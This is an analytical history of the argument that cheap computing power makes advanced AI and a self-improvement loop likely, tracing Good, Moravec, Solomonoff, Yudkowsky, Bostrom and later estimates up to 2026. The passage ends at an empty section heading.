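# Does cheap computing power make advanced AI inevitable? The hardware argument and the self-improvement loop, 1965 to 2026

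## The argument, its premises and its terms

The hardware argument is that computing power is the main obstacle to building artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or outdoes human beings at most mental work. On this view, once a machine that calculates as much as a human brain becomes cheap, building advanced AI stops depending on a few people's rare insights and becomes mostly a matter of effort. Enough researchers trying enough things on enough machines will find something that works, and the resulting AI will then help to build better AI.

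The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, later estimated when the necessary hardware would arrive. Critics have replied that a fast computer doesn't help unless people know what to run on it. Much of the disagreement is about how closely better methods follow better hardware, and whether AI that improves AI can keep doing so.

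### The terms

Hardware is the physical machine, including its chips, memory and the wiring between them. A computer performs very simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and *computing power* means either the number of operations it performs per second or the total it uses for a task. A machine that performs a billion operations per second for a thousand seconds uses a trillion in total. *Brain-equivalent hardware* is a computer that performs as many useful operations per second as a human brain is estimated to perform. Only useful operations count because much of the chemistry inside a brain cell may have no bearing on thought, and a computer could skip it.

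An algorithm is a method, such as long division, spelled out so exactly that a machine can follow it. Software is a set of algorithms in a form that a computer can run. In much of modern AI, programmers don't write out the whole method by hand. They write a learning algorithm, and the computer works through a great many examples or practice attempts, adjusting numbers inside the program a little each time so that the next answer is less wrong. This process, called training, uses computing power.

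*Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that give the same performance for less computing power. If a new method reaches last year's result with half the operations, then for that result it is equivalent to a machine twice as fast. Forecasters often combine the gains from hardware and methods into one figure, effective compute, which *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI automation, takes as its core input. A laboratory with machines ten times faster and methods five times more efficient has fifty times the effective compute it had before. Cheap chips supply the factor of ten by themselves, but the two sides disagree about whether they also bring about the factor of five. The single figure obscures this dispute because it doesn't separate the two gains.

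A *feedback loop* is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which help to build still better ones. It is also called bootstrapping or recursive self-improvement, though people use the latter term for two different things. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* (2026), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. In that sense, the loop is running as soon as AI writes code for the people who build the next AI. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and they write that no such system exists yet.

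### Inspiration and perspiration

A bicycle lock shows how computing power can replace cleverness. Suppose the lock has four dials with ten digits each, which gives 10,000 combinations. A skilled thief might know how to feel which dial is about to give. A thief with no skill can try every combination, which takes a little under three hours at one per second. A machine that tries a thousand per second needs ten seconds at most, and its owner doesn't need to know anything about locks.

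The trick has limits. With twelve dials there are a trillion combinations, and the same machine would need more than thirty years to try them all. Blind search also works only because the lock opens when the combination is right, so the thief knows when to stop. If each dial clicked faintly at its correct digit, the thief could settle the dials one at a time, in at most 120 tries. Training is closer to this case than to blind search, because the learning algorithm gets a signal about whether a small change made the answer better or worse. Someone still had to notice that such a signal existed, but using it makes an otherwise impossible search feasible, though still long.

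The two approaches are usually called inspiration and perspiration, after a saying about genius that newspapers credited to Thomas Edison. In *Quote*, a short history of the saying, Garson O'Toole (2012) found an 1898 version with two percent genius and ninety-eight percent hard work. The familiar form, one percent inspiration and ninety-nine percent perspiration, appeared in an Idaho newspaper in May 1901, though the lecturer Kate Sanborn was already playing on the two words in the early 1890s. Edison seems to have meant something close to the search in the lock example. The State of New Jersey's *Sayings of Thomas Alva Edison* includes "I work by elimination". According to Today in Science History, his engineer Samuel Insull recalled in 1919 that Edison attributed about 99 percent of genius to knowing what will not work.

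Favaro and Clark apply to AI research the saying that genius is one percent inspiration and ninety-nine percent perspiration. In their account, ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and most of the progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That is perspiration, and Anthropic expects AI to do more and more of it. As a rough test, progress counts as perspiration if a bigger budget would reliably deliver it sooner, and as inspiration otherwise. The distinction is blurred because a routine experiment may give someone a new idea. The percentages can also mislead, because if inspiration is indispensable and money cannot buy it, making all the perspiration free would not be enough.

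### The premises and what would make them false

With these terms in place, the argument has five premises.

1. A computer of finite power can do the work that a human brain does.
2. Computing power on that scale becomes cheap.
3. With enough cheap computing power, search, trial and learning replace most of the insight that building AI would otherwise take.
4. Early AI systems help to design better ones.
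5. People keep trying.

These five premises are supposed to imply that somebody will build advanced AI fairly soon after the hardware arrives, and that much stronger AI will follow. All five appear in some form in Bostrom's paper, which extends the argument to *superintelligence*, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

Philosophers have argued mostly about premise 1. It would be false if human thought relied on something that no computation can reproduce. The philosopher David Chalmers reviews the main arguments that it does in *The Singularity* (2010), his reconstruction of the case for self-improving AI. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result in logic about the limits of formal systems, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose argued that the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm captures. A dualist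 may hold that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers replies to Penrose that engineers might build an artificial system that exploits the same quantum processes. AI would then still be possible, but the hardware argument would fail, because counting ordinary operations per second would not show how close machines were to matching the brain. Bostrom calls the quantum theory implausible and assumes it is false. John Searle's objection that a perfect imitation of a brain might still understand nothing does not affect the hardware argument, which concerns what machines can do.

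Premise 2 could fail because chipmakers run out of improvements too early, or because the brain does far more useful work per second than estimated. Bostrom granted that exponential growth in computing power must stop somewhere, but he needed it only to last long enough. He also came to think that computing power per dollar matters more than the speed of the fastest single machine. That seems right for this argument, because AI researchers can make thousands of attempts once a university department can afford a brain-equivalent computer, but very few if the only one is in a weapons laboratory.

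People who agree on nearly everything else disagree about premise 3. It fails if finding the right program is like opening the twelve-dial lock with no clicks, with too many candidates to try and no sign of which are closer. It also fails if each trial takes months in the outside world, so that faster chips hardly help. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an introduction for general readers, John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field, wrote that he thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He reported that most AI researchers believed the field needed new fundamental ideas, and so nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

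The two readings lead to opposite judgments of chess programs, which had reached grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. A believer in the hardware argument would count this as a success for premise 3, but McCarthy counted it as a failure of science. He argued that the programs substituted computation for understanding, and that whenever a machine needs vastly more calculation than a person to play as well, its designers have not grasped how the task works. Both sides can be right about chess, because the hardware argument requires only that the programs win. But it also requires the same substitution to work for tasks much less suited to large-scale search than chess is.

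Bostrom's own plan for the software was to copy the brain's learning rules and the rough layout of a newborn's cortex, then let the machine learn as a child does. Neuroscientists would first have to discover a good deal. He expected better instruments and faster computers to make those discoveries possible, so they would depend more on effort than on inspiration. He acknowledged that the plan would run into trouble if each mental function depended on its own intricate inborn wiring.

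Premise 3 is also ambiguous about how AI progresses before hardware matches the brain. According to *GATE*, Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected large breakthroughs as computing power neared certain thresholds. But Moravec also held that AI improves about as quickly as researchers get faster machines, which implies steady gains. The gradual version is easier to check because it yields predictions for every year and every price of computing power. Someone who holds only the threshold version can explain any earlier disappointment by saying that the machines were not yet powerful enough.

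The loop in premise 4 could slow down or stop for several reasons. Each round of improvement might yield less than the one before. A system might excel at many tasks but be mediocre at designing AI. Or some step that AI cannot speed up might hold back the rest, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole project goes only ten times faster.

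When the loop starts also matters. In Bostrom's account it begins once AI reaches human level, so it cannot help AI reach that level. Chalmers points out that in principle a system well below human level could start the loop, if it were good enough at improving itself or designing other systems. An early loop would support premise 3, since the machines could supply some of the insight that people lack. McCarthy thought that an AI system might well raise itself to higher levels by thinking about AI, but that the field had not reached the point where this could begin.

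Premise 5 is about people and politics. Bostrom defended it by pointing to the profit at every step, the military motive, and the absence of any natural place to stop. Chalmers is more careful. He qualifies each of his premises with the words "absent defeaters", which makes it harder to mistake a conditional claim for a prophecy. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems: a disaster, a loss of interest, or deliberate prevention.

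An argument that needs five premises to be true is weaker than it feels. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gives all five together about a 33 percent chance. But a false premise would not show that advanced AI will never arrive. If McCarthy was right about the old computers, one good enough idea could have produced it on slow machines.

### Three meanings of "inevitable"

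People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean that it is possible in principle, that it is likely soon after the hardware arrives, or that nobody could prevent it. These claims rest on different premises.

The claim that advanced AI is possible in principle requires little more than premise 1, and it gives no date. Bostrom has proposed a stronger thesis, the technological completion conjecture. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* defines it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development does not cease. This thesis gives no date either, and its condition allows that people might stop development.

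The claim that AI will come soon after the hardware depends on premise 3, and one can accept that AI is possible while rejecting that timing, as Chalmers did. He gave better than even odds to human-level AI before 2100, but he regarded software as the biggest bottleneck and hardware trends as a poor guide to the date. Writers also differ greatly on what counts as "soon". Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each step beyond it, while many enthusiasts spoke of decades for the whole process.

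The claim that nobody could prevent advanced AI goes well beyond premise 5. That people *will* keep trying to build it is a forecast about their choices, and it could be true even if they were able to stop. Bostrom came near the stronger claim when he suggested that the forces behind AI might be too strong for a collective ban to be agreed and carried out. Chalmers heard similar reasoning at West Point, where cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block such research because a foreign power might then get there first. But this shows at most that no single country or company can prevent advanced AI by holding back, and it leaves open whether they could prevent it together.

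Anthropic, which is building the technology, writes that full recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". It thinks one laboratory could pause immediately but would achieve little, and that an effective pause would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop, each able to check that the others had. In July 2026 staff from the major Western AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in a statement that Clark reprinted in full. Their request makes sense only if people can still choose the pace. But cheap hardware makes any chosen pace harder to enforce. Anthropic notes that training runs are already far easier to hide than missile silos. As advanced systems need less computing power and that power becomes cheaper, any agreement would have to cover more people.

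## 1965 to 1996: machines that design machines, and the claim that computing power comes first

The idea of a self-improvement loop came before any claim about cheap hardware. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors would do better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

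The definition alone doesn't guarantee the loop, because a machine might be a better designer than any person and still be unable to design one better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap by arguing that if people designed the first machine, a designer better than people can produce a better machine, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. This argument doesn't establish how much better each machine is or how long it takes to build. Good also compared the machine with any single person, but a large team would probably build it, and a machine that outthinks every member of a team may still get less done than the team.

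Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes people, and building that machine is the hardest part. He did not explain how to build it, and he wrote that designing it would require a better understanding of the brain, of thought or of both. Much of his paper is a theory of how groups of brain cells might store memories and meanings. He guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain a vast artificial neural network, a web of simple units that imitate brain cells, and that it would learn from rewards and corrections as a child does.

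Good discussed the route up from lesser machines mainly in terms of cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the price. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would cost many times as much, and a baby Newton a small percentage more. People could educate that last machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

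This is already close to the hardware argument, because Good assumed that money and size alone would be enough to get from the lizard to Newton. He gave no evidence for this, and even noted that very large brains, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation. His guess for the date was 1978.

### Moravec's case for raw power

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that progress in AI depended mainly on hardware. He complained that many influential AI researchers treated their field like theoretical physics, expecting to discover the laws of intelligence and then build efficient machines with little trouble. He asked where space travel would be if the rocket pioneers had begun by looking for universal laws of rocket construction. Moravec thought AI was closer to engineering, and that incremental improvements and occasional insights would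 solve it if researchers had enough computing power to experiment with.

Moravec's main comparison was with aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it, but without enough power for the weight it was "heartbreakingly difficult". With enough power even a shingle would fly, and engineers could refine the wings once they had something in the air. Moravec claimed that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, which used enormous amounts of calculation in place of cleverness. They lacked the computing power to run them, so they looked for more efficient methods that might not exist.

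Moravec used animals as evidence that intelligence need not be so hard to build. It had evolved separately in octopuses and vertebrates, and birds had reached some of the same abilities as mammals using different parts of the brain. He said the cleverest species shared a large nervous system. He put animals that stay in one place at about a hundred neurons, slugs and worms at a thousand, bees at a million, animals with detailed vision at a billion, and those near human intelligence at a hundred billion. These counts fit the view that ability grows with hardware, but Moravec also described the circuits that biologists had traced as efficient and clever. Evolution had therefore been improving the wiring as well as adding neurons, and we can't tell from the counts alone which mattered more.

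He estimated the gap between brains and computers in two ways, and the results depended heavily on what he counted. The PDP-10, a large computer typical of the main AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as bringing out edges, to a picture of a million dots. He estimated that the human visual system performed 10,000 such operations every second, which made it 1.6 million times faster. He reduced this to 100,000 because a flexible computer wouldn't have to apply every operation to every part of the picture. His second method treated each of 40 billion neurons as a switch that can change a thousand times per second. That gives 40 trillion changes per second, about a million times the PDP-10's maximum. But he also calculated that the PDP-10's own components could make about a trillion changes per second if somebody rewired them for each new task, which would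 put the brain only forty times ahead.

Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to make it a hundred times cheaper in the next five years and another ten times cheaper in the five after that, so a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware by about 1986, which was much too early. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compared the best computer-controlled robots with the simpler invertebrates and hoped for reptile-like skills after another thousandfold increase in computing power. He made a new estimate for the brain in 1998.

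The 1976 essay also describes a modest feedback loop. Faster machines would let researchers test rival methods, produce efficient code with less human labour and do more mathematics by computer. These gains would in turn improve the systems that produced them, so the early programs would be "inefficient kludges busily contributing to their own improvement". Unlike Good's loop, which needs an ultraintelligent machine to start it, Moravec's starts with ordinary software tools.

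### Running the program and finding it

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a short reply, written seventeen days later, that carries John McCarthy's initials. Its author saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and thought that existing computers could reach it if people programmed them well enough. The author conceded that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase, but called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false". If Moravec knew a method that worked, the author argued, he could demonstrate it by running it slowly, since by his own figures a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

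This is a strong objection to the idea that only speed was missing, because a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. It is a weaker objection to the claim that speed helps people *find* the program, since a thousand trials take five years at nearly two days per picture.

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied on this difference in *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* (1993). He wrote that it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before hardware as powerful as a human brain existed. He allowed that a weaker computer might run a humanlike mind very slowly, but thought this farfetched because devising the software would probably take many false starts and experiments. He concluded that the hardware would first have to become substantially more powerful than the brain. On this view, researchers need most of the computing power to find a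 program that works, and the finished program may need much less.

Vinge trusted the hardware trend enough to say he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Such dates depended on estimates of how far computers lagged behind the brain, which varied enormously. At a workshop in August 1992, according to Vinge, most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Some thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than generally believed. If so, computers might be ten billion times too weak, a gap that would take about 66 years to close if computing power doubled every two years.

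Vinge thought that in this last case the hardware trend itself might fail. Chip design was becoming so complicated that further progress would need machines to do more of it, and if they couldn't, the curves would level off in the early 2000s. Faster chips would then also depend on AI, whereas the hardware argument normally assumes that they will arrive anyway and make AI possible.

### Solomonoff's equations

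Good and Moravec had described loops without working out how fast they would run. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) gave equations for one. Solomonoff's loop starts with a machine that is about as good as a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and science. People then buy more and more of these machines and set them to work as computer scientists.

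Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial together, which starts at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Then, with *t* as time in years:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, *R* is the rate of spending, and the community grows by that amount multiplied by what each dollar buys. The second makes the percentage rate of improvement in computing proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff chose *A* so that a community of constant size would halve the cost of computing every four years, as he thought was happening in 1985. A community twice as large would halve it in two. Combining the equations gives:

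dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once *c* is large, its growth rate is roughly proportional to its square, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the community becomes infinite after a finite time. If *R* is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, this takes about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting the budget by 99 percent adds only about 17 years because computing soon becomes cheap enough to make up for the smaller budget.

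Solomonoff pointed out that an infinity usually means the equations no longer describe the world, and he expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He guessed that brain-equivalent hardware cost ten million dollars in 1985, ten times what Moravec had forecast for the following year, and added in an afterthought that this might be three to ten times too low. Forty years later, ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars, and spending ten million dollars a year from then on would reach the infinity point after another eleven years, in about 2036.

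All this assumes a first machine, and Solomonoff disagreed with Moravec about what building it required. He called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought it could take between one and fifty years. He thought too few people were working on such a theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge of a field, was drawing students away. Early attempts at self-improvement had also gone badly. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had succeeded in several fields but had not found good rules of thumb for itself.

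### Yudkowsky's doubling series

In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on the dangers of AI, described the self-improvement loop in a few lines of arithmetic. Robin Hanson, then at the California Institute of Technology, had warned on the Extropians email list that each improvement in intelligence might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky (1996) answered that it would be enough for the researchers to get faster, even if they got no smarter.

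Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because researchers need two years of work to double it. Now replace them with AI systems that think as well and as fast as people, and that run on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three:

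2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Each term is half the remaining distance to four, so the sum never passes four. Computing speed would exceed every finite level within four years.

Two days later Yudkowsky announced a web page, *Staring Into The Singularity*, which also used this argument. Papworth (2005) quotes its opening in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*: computing speed doubles "every two years", then "every two years of work", then "every two subjective years". Only the first describes what people had observed. The second assumes that research effort sets the pace. The third assumes that only time as the researchers experience it counts, so a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster finishes a thousand times sooner.

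Hanson (1996) asked for an argument for that last step and objected that computer power is not the same as smartness. William Kitchen (1996), another member of the list, answered the second point for Yudkowsky by saying that the scenario already begins with human-level intelligence, so speed alone could be enough. But Kitchen found a flaw in the assumption of two subjective years. Computers were already helping to design their successors, through circuit-design tools, simulators and compilers, and the number of human designers had grown considerably. The steady doublings of the past had therefore taken more and more effort. He expected that intelligent machines might shorten the doubling time, which would then stay roughly constant. His objection also applies to Solomonoff, who used the historical rate as if a community of fixed size had produced it.

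The total time for the series depends heavily on how much work each doubling takes. If every doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the total rises from four years to eight. If it takes twice as much, the extra speed only offsets the extra work, so every doubling takes two years and progress doesn't accelerate. If it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. The arithmetic alone can't establish which case is real.

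Physical delays also prevent the series from reaching infinity in a finite time. After twenty doublings, the series allows about one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of computers. If making each generation takes three months however fast the designers think, speed eventually doubles once every three months, which is still a sixteenfold gain each year. The series also depends on speed having no upper limit. Chalmers notes that known physics rules this out, though he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the limits.

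Even if the series were correct, it would produce fast minds, but not necessarily better ones. Vinge had asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. Chalmers separates the "speed explosion" of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky from Good's intelligence explosion for this reason, and notes that either could happen without the other.

### One argument from two

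By 1996 Yudkowsky was using the hardware trend twice. He extended it forwards to get a date for machines equivalent to people, then started the doubling series from that date. Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 and that the estimate relied on extrapolating hardware trends. The argument joined Good's self-improvement loop to Moravec's price curve for computing. Good had no way to build the machine that starts the loop, and Moravec had only sketched what would happen at the end of the curve.

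The price curve is evidence about the cost of computing, but it doesn't show that fast hardware will lead to a working mind, or how fast the self-improvement loop would then run. The founders of the argument disagreed about how to get from hardware to a mind. Moravec and Vinge expected experiments on powerful machines to produce the software. Good thought people would have to understand more about the brain or about thought, and Solomonoff was waiting for a theory. Yudkowsky later marked his page obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky stopped endorsing both the date and the argument from hardware trends.

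Vinge also claimed that nobody could prevent the outcome: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that even if every government feared it, automation's economic and military advantages were so great that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. Good had been more hopeful about cooperation in 1962. He wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, and he suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would presumably decide to connect themselves.

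## 1997 and 1998: estimates of the brain's computing power and the first objections

In the early 1990s, guesses about how far computers lagged behind the brain ranged from a factor of a thousand to a factor of ten billion. Moravec and Bostrom each tried to calculate the gap instead. Moravec started from a piece of nerve tissue whose job computers could already do. Bostrom counted the signals that pass between brain cells, and his estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times higher than Moravec's. At the pace of the late 1990s, computers would make up that difference in ten to fifteen years, so it matters less than it might seem.

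### Two ways to measure a brain

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It has about 100 million nerve cells, but only a million fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain, and each fibre signals changes of brightness in one small patch of the image. Moravec treated this output as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes:

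1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

Engineers wrote this as 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, the total is 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

An advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing how a nerve cell works. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), a collection of readers' objections and Moravec's answers, Paul Hughes suggested that tiny structures inside each cell might also compute. Moravec replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his figure already included every mechanism that contributes to it.

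Scaling up from the retina to the brain is much less reliable. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells. He thought this made Moravec's figure too small, but scaling by cell count would lower it by a factor of ten to a hundred. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that he had scaled by cell count himself in the mid-1980s and got 10¹³, then switched to volume because brain cells tend to be much larger than retinal ones. He reasoned that evolution could as easily have made two small cells as one twice the size, so volume was the better guide to computing power.

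Moravec also checked his figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program used about 16,000 instructions on each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS at chess, or a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he took the closeness of the match as support for his figure. This support is weak because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

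Bostrom worked up from the parts. He assumed 10¹¹ nerve cells, each with about 5,000 synapses, the junctions where one cell signals to another. About 100 signals cross each synapse every second, and each carries perhaps 5 bits of information:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷ operations per second, in effect counting one operation for each bit. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be far lower, because large groups of cells often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He used Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the low end of his range. Sandberg's own rough count treated columns of about 100 cells as the basic units and gave 10¹⁶. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods and consulted more than 30 experts for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

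Much of the gap between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ depends on how well programmers understand the brain. At 10¹⁷, they can imitate every cell separately. At 10¹⁴, they have only a thousand instructions per second for each cell, which Moravec said was probably too few to simulate a real one. His figure assumed very efficient programs that reproduce what a group of a thousand cells does together. Bostrom objected that if people had to build a whole artificial brain to find these shortcuts, they would learn them only after human-level AI already existed. The hardware argument therefore can't rest on a fixed target for computing power, because people need more of it when they understand the brain less.

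### When the hardware would arrive

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 trillion operations per second. Reaching 10¹⁴ would take about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷ about sixteen. Bostrom assumed that each doubling took 12 to 18 months.

| Operations per second | Machine | Expected date | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Bostrom |
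| 10¹⁴ | Machines available to AI researchers | Up to ten years later | Bostrom |
| 10¹⁴ | Home computer | Before 2030 | Moravec |
| 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Bostrom |

The first of these forecasts did well, as a supercomputer had passed 10¹⁴ by October 2005. But Moravec didn't think supercomputers would matter much. He asked why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

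David Villa, another commentator, thought the expensive machine could be worth buying. If twenty million dollars bought something close to human intelligence, thirty or forty million might buy something beyond it, which could then improve itself. Moravec answered that such a project would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that nobody with that much money thought AI was important enough. He also thought it was better to wait than to spend more, because the computing power a given budget could buy was doubling every year, so doubling the budget would save only a year.

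Both men had to assume that chips would keep improving. Moravec noted that engineers in the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip measured about three micrometres, had also predicted the end of progress, and that manufacturers had then solved the problems with methods already in research laboratories. Bostrom, who was more cautious, thought the past trend was a poor guide beyond about fifteen years. After that, forecasters would have to ask what was physically possible, and they could learn from this what people could build, but not when.

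Even Moravec expected intelligence to lag behind the hardware. A year or so later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that machines performing 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after his date for home computers of the same power.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

By 1998 AI had a long record of disappointment, which Moravec blamed on weak hardware. Computers in general had become about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had spent those three decades on machines of roughly 1 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of an insect. Funding had fallen and more research groups were sharing it, so as prices dropped, laboratories bought cheaper computers rather than more powerful ones. A 1 MIPS machine cost millions of dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 by the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later,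 and only $1,000 by 1990.

After 1990 nobody needed to buy cheaper computers, so the power available to each AI program began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Machines started to read text, recognise speech and drive cross-country. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

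Moravec's most useful evidence is that these programs needed less handcrafting as computers became faster. At 1 MIPS, programmers crafted every detail of the best vision programs by hand. At 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. The speech recogniser Sphinx II, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Computing power was replacing some of the programmer's ingenuity, as the hardware argument requires, but Sphinx II also needed the recordings, which faster chips did not supply.

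Chess comes closest to a controlled comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines while the rest of AI had little computing power. Moravec credited the rise from hopeless play to world champion to a few good ideas, a store of known openings and endings, careful tuning, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could explore. Go was a harder test for his view. In 2007 McCarthy still described Go programs as "very bad players, in spite of considerable effort", because nobody had worked out how to divide a position into parts and analyse how they interacted.

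Bostrom accepted Moravec's explanation and drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that because AI could not have succeeded on the old machines, its failures did not count against future success. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks those failures prove AI impossible, but it does not show that hardware was the only thing missing.

### Bostrom on software, the loop and demand

Bostrom did not expect fast chips alone to produce the software. He made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough to carry out his plan of copying the infant brain. On his dates, the fastest computers might be ready four to eight years before the software.

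He had reasons to think there was not too much to discover. The brain might use only two or three learning rules. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks much the same from one region to another, and one region can often take over another's function. When experimenters redirected visual nerves into the hearing region of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. These results suggest that the brain develops much of its ability through general learning and does not need a separate inborn design for each ability.

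Whales and dolphins are a difficult case for this view, because some have much larger cortices than people and none has human language. Bostrom suggested that a few simple settings might explain the difference, since evolution had too little time to add much new wiring to the human brain. Even if he is right, finding those settings could take a long time.

Bostrom underrated backpropagation, an existing method that trains an artificial neural network by working backwards from its errors to decide how to adjust each connection. He thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand units but scaled badly beyond that. Companies now use it to train networks with many billions of adjustable numbers. His mistake favours the hardware argument, since researchers did not need further advances in neuroscience to find at least one important learning rule.

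Once human-level AI existed, Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon. Even if nobody improved the software, new chips would make the AI think twice as fast after about eighteen months. If one AI became expert in a field, others could copy its program and skip the training. Each further improvement would be worth much more money, so investment would rise. The copying argument is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being good at research. Running a trained program on another machine avoids the teaching that each new human expert needs.

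Bostrom was less sure that people would keep trying once AI reached human level, because he could imagine strong political opposition at that point. He thought development "might well" continue even if policymakers could not be certain that AI was safe, partly because some people would not mind machines gradually displacing humans. In his conclusion, he predicted that people would "probably" build superintelligence even with no guarantee of safety, but he gave no further argument for moving from "might well" to "probably".

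### Computing power or knowledge?

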